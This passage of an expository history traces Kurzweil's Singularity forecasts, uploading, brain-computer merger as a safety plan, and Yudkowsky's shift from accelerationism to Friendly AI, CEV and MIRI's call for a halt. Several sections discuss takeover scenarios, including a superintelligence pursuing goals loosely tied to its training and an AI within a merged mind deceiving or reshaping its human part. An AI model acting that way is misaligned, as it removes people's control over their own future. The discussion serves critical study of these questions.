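In this account, progress accelerates because each generation of tools helps to build the next. In Kurzweil's simplest model, the power of computers depends on what people know about building them, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power of computers. This produces ordinary exponential growth, the case where k is 1 in the equation for Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil then added exponentially growing spending on computers, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. He called the result double exponential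 growth, and this does follow from his assumptions, but the formula he printed has time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly.

By Kurzweil's count, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a new method always arrives in time. Computing has an impressive record, but airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s. Concorde did begin a new curve, but airlines retired it in 2003 because it cost too much to run. Demand explains why engineers look for a successor to a fading technology, but it doesn't guarantee they will find one.

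### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will contain roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. This overstates the total, because the rate is lower for the rest of the decade. If the rate grows continuously, the total is 10/ln 2 × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years.

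| Decade | Rate at the end (2000 = 1) | Years of progress, counted at the final rate | Years of progress, with continuous growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| 2010s | 4 | 40 | 29 |
| 2020s | 8 | 80 | 58 |
| 2050s | 64 | 640 | 462 |
| 2090s | 1,024 | 10,240 | 7,387 |
| Whole century | | 20,460 | about 14,800 |

Kurzweil also wrote that people would see a century of progress in 25 calendar years, which suggests that he counted each decade at its final rate. Counted that way, two full decades and half of a third give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years, whereas continuous growth gives only 67.

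The more important assumption is that the doubling continues until 2100. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Kurzweil said that the next 90 years would bring as much change as the last 10,000. Under his assumption, the last decade of a century contributes about half of that century's progress. If the rate levelled off in 2050 at 32 times its level in 2000, the century would contain only about 2,000 years of progress. Bess, in *Appendix L*, a note on Kurzweil's forecasts, objects that enough rounds of doubling will exceed what physical reality can bear.

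The sum also treats progress as a single quantity, although Kurzweil gave no unit for it. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that doubling every decade means growth of about 7% a year. If growth had always been that fast, people would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the previous million years. Kurzweil could reply that growth used to be slower, which would make the earlier total larger.

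That reply doesn't justify his account of the recent past. In *Reinventing humanity*, he estimated that the whole twentieth century had achieved about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that people would achieve another 20 by 2014. By that estimate, those fourteen years should have brought as much progress as the century that produced antibiotics, aviation and nuclear power. They may have done so in computing, but life expectancy in the United States rose by nearly 30 years during the twentieth century and by only about two between 2000 and 2014. Kurzweil had extended a trend in information technology to progress in general.

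### The dates and the merger

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeats his 1999 forecast that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and cannot tell the machine from a person. Many observers in 1999 thought this would never happen. Kurzweil notes that a 2018 survey of AI experts still pointed to about 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, but that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029.

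The other date, 2045, is for the Singularity itself. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached it in his 2005 book. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy as much. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, as he expected by 2030, each year's purchases would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The threshold of a billion is arbitrary, and choosing a million or a trillion would give a different date from the same curve. The calculation also covers only hardware, though Kurzweil acknowledged that computing power alone would not be enough for intelligence.

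For Kurzweil, the Singularity is the merger of human and machine intelligence. In 2001 he predicted that by around 2030 people would be able to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of the brain. These "nanobots" would communicate wirelessly with neurons and with each other, and could leave on command. In an essay reprinted in *celebrating* (2020), Kurzweil stressed that artificial intelligence would work at billions of places inside the brain, rather than through "just one thin pipe" between the brain and a machine.

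The 2024 book describes people connecting the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Kurzweil expects the non-biological part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by then, and the expansion to be many millionfold by 2045.

This is why Kurzweil does not expect a struggle between people and machines. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* describes his career as an attempt to correct the view that AI is an external threat. "It won't be us versus AI," he says in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a report on an interview with him. If people and AI become the same beings, there will be no separate AI to which people could lose control.

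But Kurzweil's 2001 essay allows that people without enhancements could lose control. Progress, he wrote, "will literally get out of our control", and these people will stop believing that they have a hand on the plug. Superhuman minds would look to them like "transcendent servants", although fulfilling their wishes would occupy only a trivial part of those minds' abilities. Like Bernal's human zoo, this outcome would fall outside Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control if enhanced people were still in charge.

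Kurzweil's argument that the new intelligence will be human also needs more support. He wrote that it should count as human because it is "fully derivative of the human-machine civilization". But a mind's origin doesn't determine its goals, and a machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would be derivative of that civilisation too.

### What changed by 2024

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps the timetable but changes some of the reasoning behind it. In 2001 Kurzweil reported that computing power per dollar was growing faster than exponentially, with a doubling time of one year. In 2024 he described the growth as roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. He calculates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, whereas eighteen annual doublings would have produced a factor of more than 260,000. Growth has been very fast by most standards,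 but his later figures do not show the acceleration he had predicted.

Kurzweil's expected route to AI has also changed. In 2001 he thought the most compelling approach was to scan the human brain and copy its design. The newer book credits large neural networks with much of the progress. It also expects superhuman AI to help engineers build the brain-computer interfaces, which means machines would surpass people before people could merge with them.

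Kurzweil's tone has become slightly more anxious. In 2001 he warned about engineered diseases and runaway nanobots but concluded that the Singularity was "not a grave danger to be avoided". In 2024 he still expected life to become profoundly better, but wrote that "if we fail, our very survival is in question".

### Whether an uploaded person survives

Uploading might destroy the original brain, which implants leave in place. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a gradual way to upload a mind. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that simulates each neuron in it. The patient presses a button to switch between the real layer and the simulated one. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. In the end, the skull is empty and the mind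 is running on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

Moravec believed that the patient would survive because a person is a pattern, and the material that carries the pattern doesn't matter. Kurzweil supported this theory by comparing himself to the shape water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream. The shape persists even though the water changes every moment, just as a person persists while the body replaces its molecules.

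Kurzweil also explained the most serious objection to the theory. Suppose that scientists scan him while he sleeps, build a perfect copy and tell him in the morning that they no longer need his old body. The copy has his pattern and remembers being him, but Kurzweil is still lying in bed. He would conclude that the copy is someone else and that destroying his old body would kill him.

David Chalmers replied to this objection in 2010 with an argument from gradual replacement. If surgeons replaced 1% of a person's brain each month with parts that work the same way, the person would surely survive the first month, and no later month seems different in kind. After a hundred months the whole brain would be artificial, yet the person would never have died. The surgeons could also work faster, finishing in days, minutes or even seconds. It is hard to name a speed at which the person would no longer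 survive, so even a rapid upload that destroys the brain may preserve the person. Chalmers was less sure about rapid uploading and thought gradual replacement was safer.

Kurzweil had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Gradual replacement leaves an artificial brain and no original, just as copying a brain and destroying the original does. He reasoned that if copying and destroying kills the person, gradual replacement must too, though nobody would notice. But ordinary bodies also replace their material, so this reasoning seems to imply that everyone is constantly dying, a puzzle he left unsolved.

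Chalmers starts from the more secure premise, since almost everyone believes they survive the replacement of a small part. But arguments from small steps can mislead. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. The comparison with ordinary bodies is also imperfect, because the body replaces molecules with others of the same kind, while Moravec's surgeon replaces living cells with a program.

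The patient's button cannot show whether the program is conscious, because a simulation that worked perfectly would report feeling no different whether or not it felt anything. Kurzweil held that no objective test can establish that something is conscious, and he predicted only that people would come to accept machines' claims to be conscious.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories, intentions and character, not identity. A copy could continue these even if it were not strictly the same person, which makes the question of identity less urgent. The argument may comfort someone who is dying anyway, but it gives a healthy person little reason to let a surgeon destroy their brain.

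If the copy objection is right, uploading everybody would kill the people it was supposed to save and leave digital beings who remembered being human. A successionist might be satisfied with that result, but most supporters of merger want to survive the transition themselves.

### Merger as a safety strategy

Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain implants. He argued that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like its pets. He thought phones and computers already extend our minds, but we can send information to them only as fast as we speak or move our fingers. He argued that a fast enough connection to the brain would let people keep up with AI and make it an extension of their own will. Keeping up with AI and directing it are separate benefits, since someone could think faster with an AI's help and still have no power over what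 it did.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet and only one can. He therefore thought that a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". In his view, people could either become the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He didn't insist on implants, and suggested that people might merge by all becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

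The argument assumes that an AI would want to dominate. If developers could build one that didn't, people would not need to merge with it to avoid a contest. Otherwise, it is unclear why the AI would accept humans as partners. Altman wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but connecting two minds does not make either care about the other, just as sharing a biology does not stop people from fighting wars.

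Altman also believed that the merger had already begun. He wrote that phones tell us what to do, that social media feeds determine how we feel, and that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. In these examples, people lose control by becoming more closely connected to machines, which resembles what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

Altman still uses the idea. In a 2025 blog post quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". On 1 May 2026, according to The Nation (2026), he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation compares this with the 2017 essay and reads it as an attempt to calm people worried about layoffs. But the two statements are compatible, because Altman had proposed merger as the alternative to replacement.

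Altman also helped to found Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI led an investment in it on 15 January 2026, as the critical blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) notes. Merge Labs has announced that it wants to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes inside the brain. Altman therefore leads a company that is trying to build superintelligence, and he has an interest in the success of another that might sell protection against it. That is a reason to want evidence from people without such an interest, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

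Some people also support merging with machines because they consider other forms of protection too burdensome. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on technology would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It predicts that people will accept the risks instead, and expresses doubt that they can keep their collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines fuse faster.

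### What implants can do

Today's implants are medical devices for people with severe disabilities. Neuralink placed its first implant in a person in January 2024, and said two years later that 21 people had enrolled in its trials. The device has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. A computer learns which patterns of brain activity accompany an intended movement, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand.

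Neuralink reported in May 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits per second in a test of cursor control, equivalent to making eight choices a second between two equally likely options. The company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant had given a man who could not use his hands nearly the speed of someone who could, which was a remarkable medical result, but it had not made him faster than other people.

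Other teams have decoded speech. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported in *Nature* that a woman with paralysis could communicate at 62 words per minute through implanted electrodes. The computer got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A team at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that a man with motor neurone disease had reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, at about 32 words per minute. Ordinary conversation runs at around 150 words per minute.

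These devices read intentions that a person already has. Other implants, such as those that restore some hearing or reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease, send signals into the nervous system. Neither kind adds a new layer of abstract thought, as Kurzweil's cloud connection would.

More electrodes may not help as much as Musk expects. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving puzzles. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything. If the limit lies in the brain's own decisions rather than the fingers, most of a faster connection's capacity will go unused. Kurzweil's proposal to expand the brain itself might avoid this limit, but it would require far more than a connection for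 sending messages.

### Whether merger would keep people in control

Scott Alexander doesn't expect humans and AI to merge by default. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he observes that people have never merged with their tools. Surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea, and a calculator implanted in the head would not be much better than a handheld one. He argues that merging with an AI in a stronger sense would require rewiring so much of a person's brain that it might no longer be theirs.

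Alexander's other objection is that the human part would soon hold the system back. He writes that for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but that the human now adds nothing. Vinge had recommended such teams as a step towards intelligence amplification. Alexander gives no match results to support the dates, but nobody seriously expects a grandmaster to improve the moves of today's best programs.

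Chess may exaggerate the problem, because its rules and goal are fixed. In most work, somebody also has to decide what is worth doing, and a person can contribute that even when a machine is better at every step. That is a reason to keep humans in charge of goals, but a merged mind might still lose to an AI that never had to consult a human. If competition is as strong as Vinge believed, owners of merged systems would face pressure to consult the human part less and less.

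The timing is also unfavourable. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and connections between the neocortex and the cloud in the 2030s. Even if he is right about both, machines will surpass people before people merge with them. Implants need surgery and years of clinical trials, and Neuralink took more than seven years to reach its first patient, while developers can copy a new AI model immediately.

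The technology would have to improve enormously. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or about 84 million for each electrode in Neuralink's implant. If each electrode recorded one neuron, the number of electrodes would have to double about 26 times to cover them all. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled roughly every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 26 doublings would take more than 180 years. A useful merger might need only a small fraction of the neurons, and new methods may bring faster progress, but even a few years of delay would mean that superintelligence arrived first.

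Kurzweil answers that superhuman AI will help to design the interfaces. People would then have to trust an AI they had not merged with to build a device inside their brains. If they could trust it to do this honestly, they would already have solved much of the problem that merging was supposed to solve. Good's proviso about a docile machine was circular in a similar way.

A connection to the brain also creates a new way to lose control. Kurzweil himself asked "who is controlling the nanobots?" and warned that governments, extremists or a clever individual might use them to monitor or even direct people's thoughts. He was encouraged that computer users had contained software viruses, and expected people to defend themselves more vigorously against anything deadly. But if an attacker had changed a person's thoughts, that person might not want to be defended. Even without an attack, a company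 that could update the software in its customers' brains would have unusual power over them.

If all these difficulties disappeared and a person merged with an AI a thousand times as capable, the human part would contribute about 0.1% of the thinking. It could still be in control, just as a driver steers a heavy lorry with small hand movements. But the lorry responds because its makers designed it to and it has no aims of its own. If the AI part had its own aims, it could ignore or deceive the human part, or gradually change what that part wanted.

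Even a merged mind that faithfully followed its human part would be only as good as that person's goals, which is why Vinge had worried about a "sinister elite." Merged people would need to care about those who could not afford an implant or did not want one, just as an unmerged AI would need to care about humans.

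## How a movement to speed up the Singularity became a movement to make AI safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky began as a transhumanist who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what was right and do it. He gave up this belief in the early 2000s, and the institute he had founded to build superintelligence began working on how to make it safe. The institute now campaigns to stop everyone from building it.

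### The Extropians

Max More, a British philosopher, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, founded the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The web page *Extropianism* presents the movement as a response to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who thought, like Thomas Malthus, that population would outgrow the food supply.

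An early version of More's Extropian Principles called for boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which arises when free people cooperate without a central authority. When he revised them, some members preferred the old wording, including Elaine Walker, who found it easy to remember "and to chant". In *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied with some principles of his own and asked what she thought of them.

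This exchange took place on the Extropians' mailing list, which started in 1991 and had Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom among its contributors. Also in 1991, Mark Potts, an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus, introduced the word "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed that technological progress would cause a singularity.

### "As fast as possible"

As a teenager, Yudkowsky borrowed a library book containing Vinge's story *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled reading Vinge's sentence about the world passing beyond our understanding and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced it to the Extropians' list in *Sites* and said it included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

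The same message introduced "Algernon's Law", which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a small change to the brain made people cleverer without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. The law is a reason to expect side effects from intelligence amplification, though a trait that was a disadvantage for hunter-gatherers, such as a brain that burns more energy, might be harmless today.

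On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed starting an AI industry based on open-source software and creating an institution to pursue the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, gave 2010 as the target date for the Singularity. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then added a note to the plan saying that the institute's creation had made much of it obsolete (Yudkowsky, 2000).

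*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined Potts's word "Singularitarian" to mean someone who wants greater-than-human intelligence and works to create it. A Singularitarian also could not seek a private Singularity. This ruled out anyone who wanted to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind, and anyone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity had to be willing to die too.

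He had several reasons for hurrying. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to lead to a short global war, so he thought AI had to come first. He also thought no species could avoid the issue forever. And about 150,000 people were dying every day, and a superintelligence might have saved them.

He opposed slowing down even nanotechnology, which he feared. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one technology would soon lead to laws against the others. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

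His case for speed depended on what the superintelligence would do. He wrote that someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that at least intelligence "can have conscience". If the superintelligence had none, building it first would only replace one danger with another. But he also took a position very close to AI successionism. Even if every superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, he wrote, creating one might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

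### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his earlier mistakes. He reconstructed his reasoning of 1997 in one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which the website Read the Sequences reproduces. The argument starts with the possibility that nothing has any value. Let p be the probability of this, and let V be the value of an action if life does have a meaning. The action's expected value is then

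p × 0 + (1 − p) × V

The first term is zero for every action, so it never affects which action is best. As long as p is less than 1, people can act as if life has a meaning. This step is valid.

But people had argued about that meaning for 2,500 years, so he concluded that they needed a superintelligence to find it. He also thought he could answer critics who objected that it might wipe out humanity. Either they believed that wiping out humanity was right, or they believed that nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

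Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that understood what makes an action right would have to act on it. His argument therefore left out the possibility that a machine could understand that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway. People who steal while knowing that stealing is wrong give some reason to doubt his assumption.

The argument fails even if, as some philosophers hold, nobody can sincerely judge an action wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. A machine without that motivation would not be making moral judgements in their sense, but it could still predict exactly which actions people would call wrong and choose them.

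### How he changed his mind

The change took several years, roughly from 2000 to 2003 according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, though Yudkowsky warned that he could not be sure of the order of events. By 2001 he thought developers should design an AI to be friendly, but only as a precaution, in case intelligence did not make it good by itself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he criticised himself for noticing the problem and still not saying "Stop". He blamed this mostly on his reluctance to admit that he wasn't ready to start programming.

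He described the decisive step in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, also on Read the Sequences. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which designs things without thinking. Then, for a science fiction story, he invented a mindless physical effect that forced particular outcomes. With three examples, he could ask what they had in common, and he concluded that each was an "optimization process", something that steers the future into a small part of what is possible.

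An AI of this kind needs a model that predicts the outcome of each available action and a utility function that scores those outcomes. It takes the action with the best predicted score. A better model makes the AI more effective at achieving high-scoring outcomes, but doesn't change how they are scored. If the utility function counted paperclips, a more intelligent AI would produce more paperclips. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

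Yudkowsky then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. A machine without a purpose yet has a reason to collect whatever would be useful for any purpose. His design gave the AI no way to find a purpose, so it would have kept collecting.

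His reasoning shows that a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals, which is enough to refute the 1997 argument that nobody needed to worry about the machine's goals. It does not show how likely such goals are, because that depends on how developers set them, and some methods may be much better than others.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky began to work on the machine's goals before he had fully given up his old view. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that make plans in the real world and act in ways that benefit people without harming them. The methods for making an AI friendly had to keep working when it became far more intelligent than its makers, so they could not depend on the AI being stupid or having false beliefs. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

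He illustrated friendly behaviour with an imaginary country where two political factions both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side of the road is safer to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and direct the cars there. He wanted the AI to pursue the purpose behind people's instructions, so that it would still act well if a programmer had the facts wrong. A perfect Friendly AI, he wrote, would act well even if every programmer had misunderstood what friendliness was. If somebody wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI would redesign itself to follow it.

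The traffic example is easy because the factions agree on what they want. People who disagree about abortion or the treatment of animals often disagree about more than the facts, so they might still disagree if they knew more.

Others wanted to train a machine to value human happiness. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested that it could recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. In *Magical Categories* he quotes Hibbard's reply that a system better than humans at recognising expressions would not be fooled by molecular pictures of smiling faces.

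Hibbard was right about recognition, and today's AI models can easily tell a person from a drawing. But a machine that recognises real smiles perfectly could still produce them by drugging everyone, because recognising smiles accurately doesn't give it the goal of making people happy in the way they would choose.

Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

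### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for Friendly AI. He suggested that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and do that. "Volition" means what someone wants on reflection, "extrapolated" means that the AI predicts it, and "coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's wishes agree.

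The AI would start from the wishes of everyone alive at the time. Its programmers would have no more say than anyone else, and they would not decide whether to include other animals. If humanity's extrapolated wishes included giving chimpanzees a say, the next version of the system would give them one. The AI would then idealise each person's wishes in four ways.

| People as they would be if they… | Yudkowsky's example |
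|---|---|
| knew more | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he really wants box B. |
| thought faster | Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would prefer a simpler method with three ropes and a teddy bear. |
| were more the people they wished they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred is never a reason to kill. If he hated less, the wish would horrify him. |
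| had grown up farther together | People form their views partly by living with others, so the AI should not predict what each would think alone in a padded cell. |

The AI would also estimate how reliable each prediction was. "Spread" meant that a person's wishes could develop in many different directions, and "muddle" meant that the wishes were self-contradictory. "Distance" meant how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, who would agree immediately at a short distance but would not understand the wish at a long one.

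When people's wishes conflicted, the AI would consider how strong and clear each preference was, as well as how many people held it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but suppose the AI multiplied the percentage of people who held a preference by its strength on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority's preference had a strength of 0.1 and the minority's 0.8, the majority would score 6 and the minority 8, so the minority would win.

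The AI would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He gave the example of people's future selves having an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't make people fill their lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes were too chaotic to combine, it would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

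The resulting machine would have almost unlimited power. Yudkowsky wrote that it could "tear apart a god like tinfoil". He hoped it would use this power to provide emergency help and set a few simple background rules, similar to laws of nature, and leave people to run their own lives. Its first task, however, would be to find out what kind of system people wanted in its place. Yudkowsky explained on his mailing list SL4 that humanity's combined wishes might call for running something other than a Friendly AI.

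He considered letting a "Last Judge" examine the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, and he would let them try at most three versions of the method. Eventually they would start the AI irrevocably, and then nobody could stop it unless its own rules allowed this. That would fit the wording of Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

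Yudkowsky thought that humanity would stay in charge, because the AI's decisions would come from human wishes. He expected direct voting to replace its predictions once people had grown wise enough. But people can influence a decision without controlling it. A woman whose guardian faithfully follows her considered wishes still depends on him to keep doing so if she can't dismiss him. Later supporters of handing power to AI face the same problem.

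### Objections and second thoughts

The most obvious objection to the plan is that nobody knew how to build such an AI. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for anyone using ordinary programming. He was instead imagining an intelligent AI that could learn to extrapolate people's wishes. This makes the plan less absurd, but the AI's makers would need to be sure that it was pursuing those wishes before anyone could check its answers.

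LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists a second problem, that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky answered that many disagreements come from factual mistakes or from impulses that people would rather not have, and that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This argument is weaker for shared prejudices. If most people despised the same small group, their wishes would also reinforce each other, and the plan would depend on idealisation to remove the hatred.

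Yudkowsky had admitted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after idealisation, they might vote to exclude the remaining 20%. This troubled a correspondent, Christian Rovner, who wanted some rights to be safe from any majority. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who wrote such rights into the AI would be taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

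To explain this refusal, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. They could not usefully advise an atheist in his position to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. Their best advice to him would be to distrust his present opinions and include everyone in the extrapolation. He thought he should follow the advice he would want them to follow.

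The thought experiment is a strong argument against programmers imposing their own religion or politics, but a weaker one against basic protections that nearly everyone would want for themselves, such as a rule against torture. Yudkowsky's method isn't neutral either. He acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and somebody must also decide how far to extrapolate people's wishes and how to weigh strong wishes against widely held ones.

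Another correspondent, Samantha Atkins, asked why humanity should rely on what she called an alien gift instead of improving itself. He answered that the AI would give people breathing space to grow up, and that its human makers would have intended this help. He had explained who would deserve the credit, but Atkins was worried that people would no longer solve their own problems.

It is also unclear why an idealised self should have authority over the real one. Yudkowsky would not let a friend or politician overrule Fred after Fred had heard the argument and still disagreed, because people are too ready to interfere in each other's lives. He gave the AI more freedom because, he argued, it could predict better and would lack this tendency. But Fred could not independently check either claim.

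Yudkowsky wrote in the essay itself that it had become obsolete within two days, because he had confused a method for asking what future people want with a description of a nice place to live. His rules for weighing agreement were part of that description, and building them into the first version of the AI might make it too hard for people to replace those rules. He kept the central idea, however, and Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, still recommended it over programming an AI with any single moral theory. Yudkowsky later wrote that the method was too complicated for the first advanced AI, which should have a much more limited task.

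### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The institute's purpose changed along with its founder's views. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute still used its old name, and since 2006 it had run the Singularity Summit, a conference it created with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

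In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Yudkowsky complained that "Singularity" once had a narrower meaning and had since acquired unpleasant associations. The new name appears on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their argument about how suddenly AI would advance.

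The institute's warnings also helped the industry it feared. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, approached Thiel for money around the time of the 2010 Summit, and he became an early investor. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman had his own reasons for saying so, and other investors might have funded the same research. But his remark fits Fisher and Severini's point that believing in such a machine can drive a race to build it.

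### The call to stop

For most of the 2010s MIRI did mathematical research on how to align advanced AI. By 2024 its leaders thought this work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and their main goal had become persuading governments to halt development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue once it has far more power. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence might likewise pursue a goal only loosely related to what its makers rewarded. It would need the Earth's resources to achieve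 that goal, and people would have no second chance to correct the mistake.

This argument is a good reason to doubt that well-behaved AI systems will stay that way when they become much more powerful, but it is less convincing as a proof that everyone would die. Developers can test a system and deliberately retrain it, and evolution had no equivalent process. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a system too weak to take over cannot show what it would do once it was strong enough.

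They want an international treaty to stop the race. As an example of a safe limit, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban research on more efficient AI, because better methods would let people do more with fewer chips.

In 2000 Yudkowsky had said that suppressing the development of dangerous technologies was suicide. But he already supported controls on the spread of nuclear weapons, and the proposed treaty resembles those controls. It applies to every country, which partly answers his old objection that a ban would leave the work to outlaws. The most advanced AI also needs large numbers of chips from very few factories, so inspectors would know where to look. He went further in *Time* magazine in 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.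 A treaty of this kind would require far more coercion than he could have accepted as a young Extropian.

### The hopes he kept

Yudkowsky still has many of the hopes that made him a transhumanist. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which he replaced several years later with a longer series of posts, he asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. He described simple background rules that a Friendly AI might set, and gave ageing and death as examples of existing rules he would want to abolish. He looked forward to a future in which "stars and galaxies become our cities". He has also signed up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

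He and Soares also favour research on making people more intelligent, partly in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment. He had once hoped instead that AI would save humanity before people could destroy themselves. Algernon's Law suggests that raising human intelligence will be difficult.

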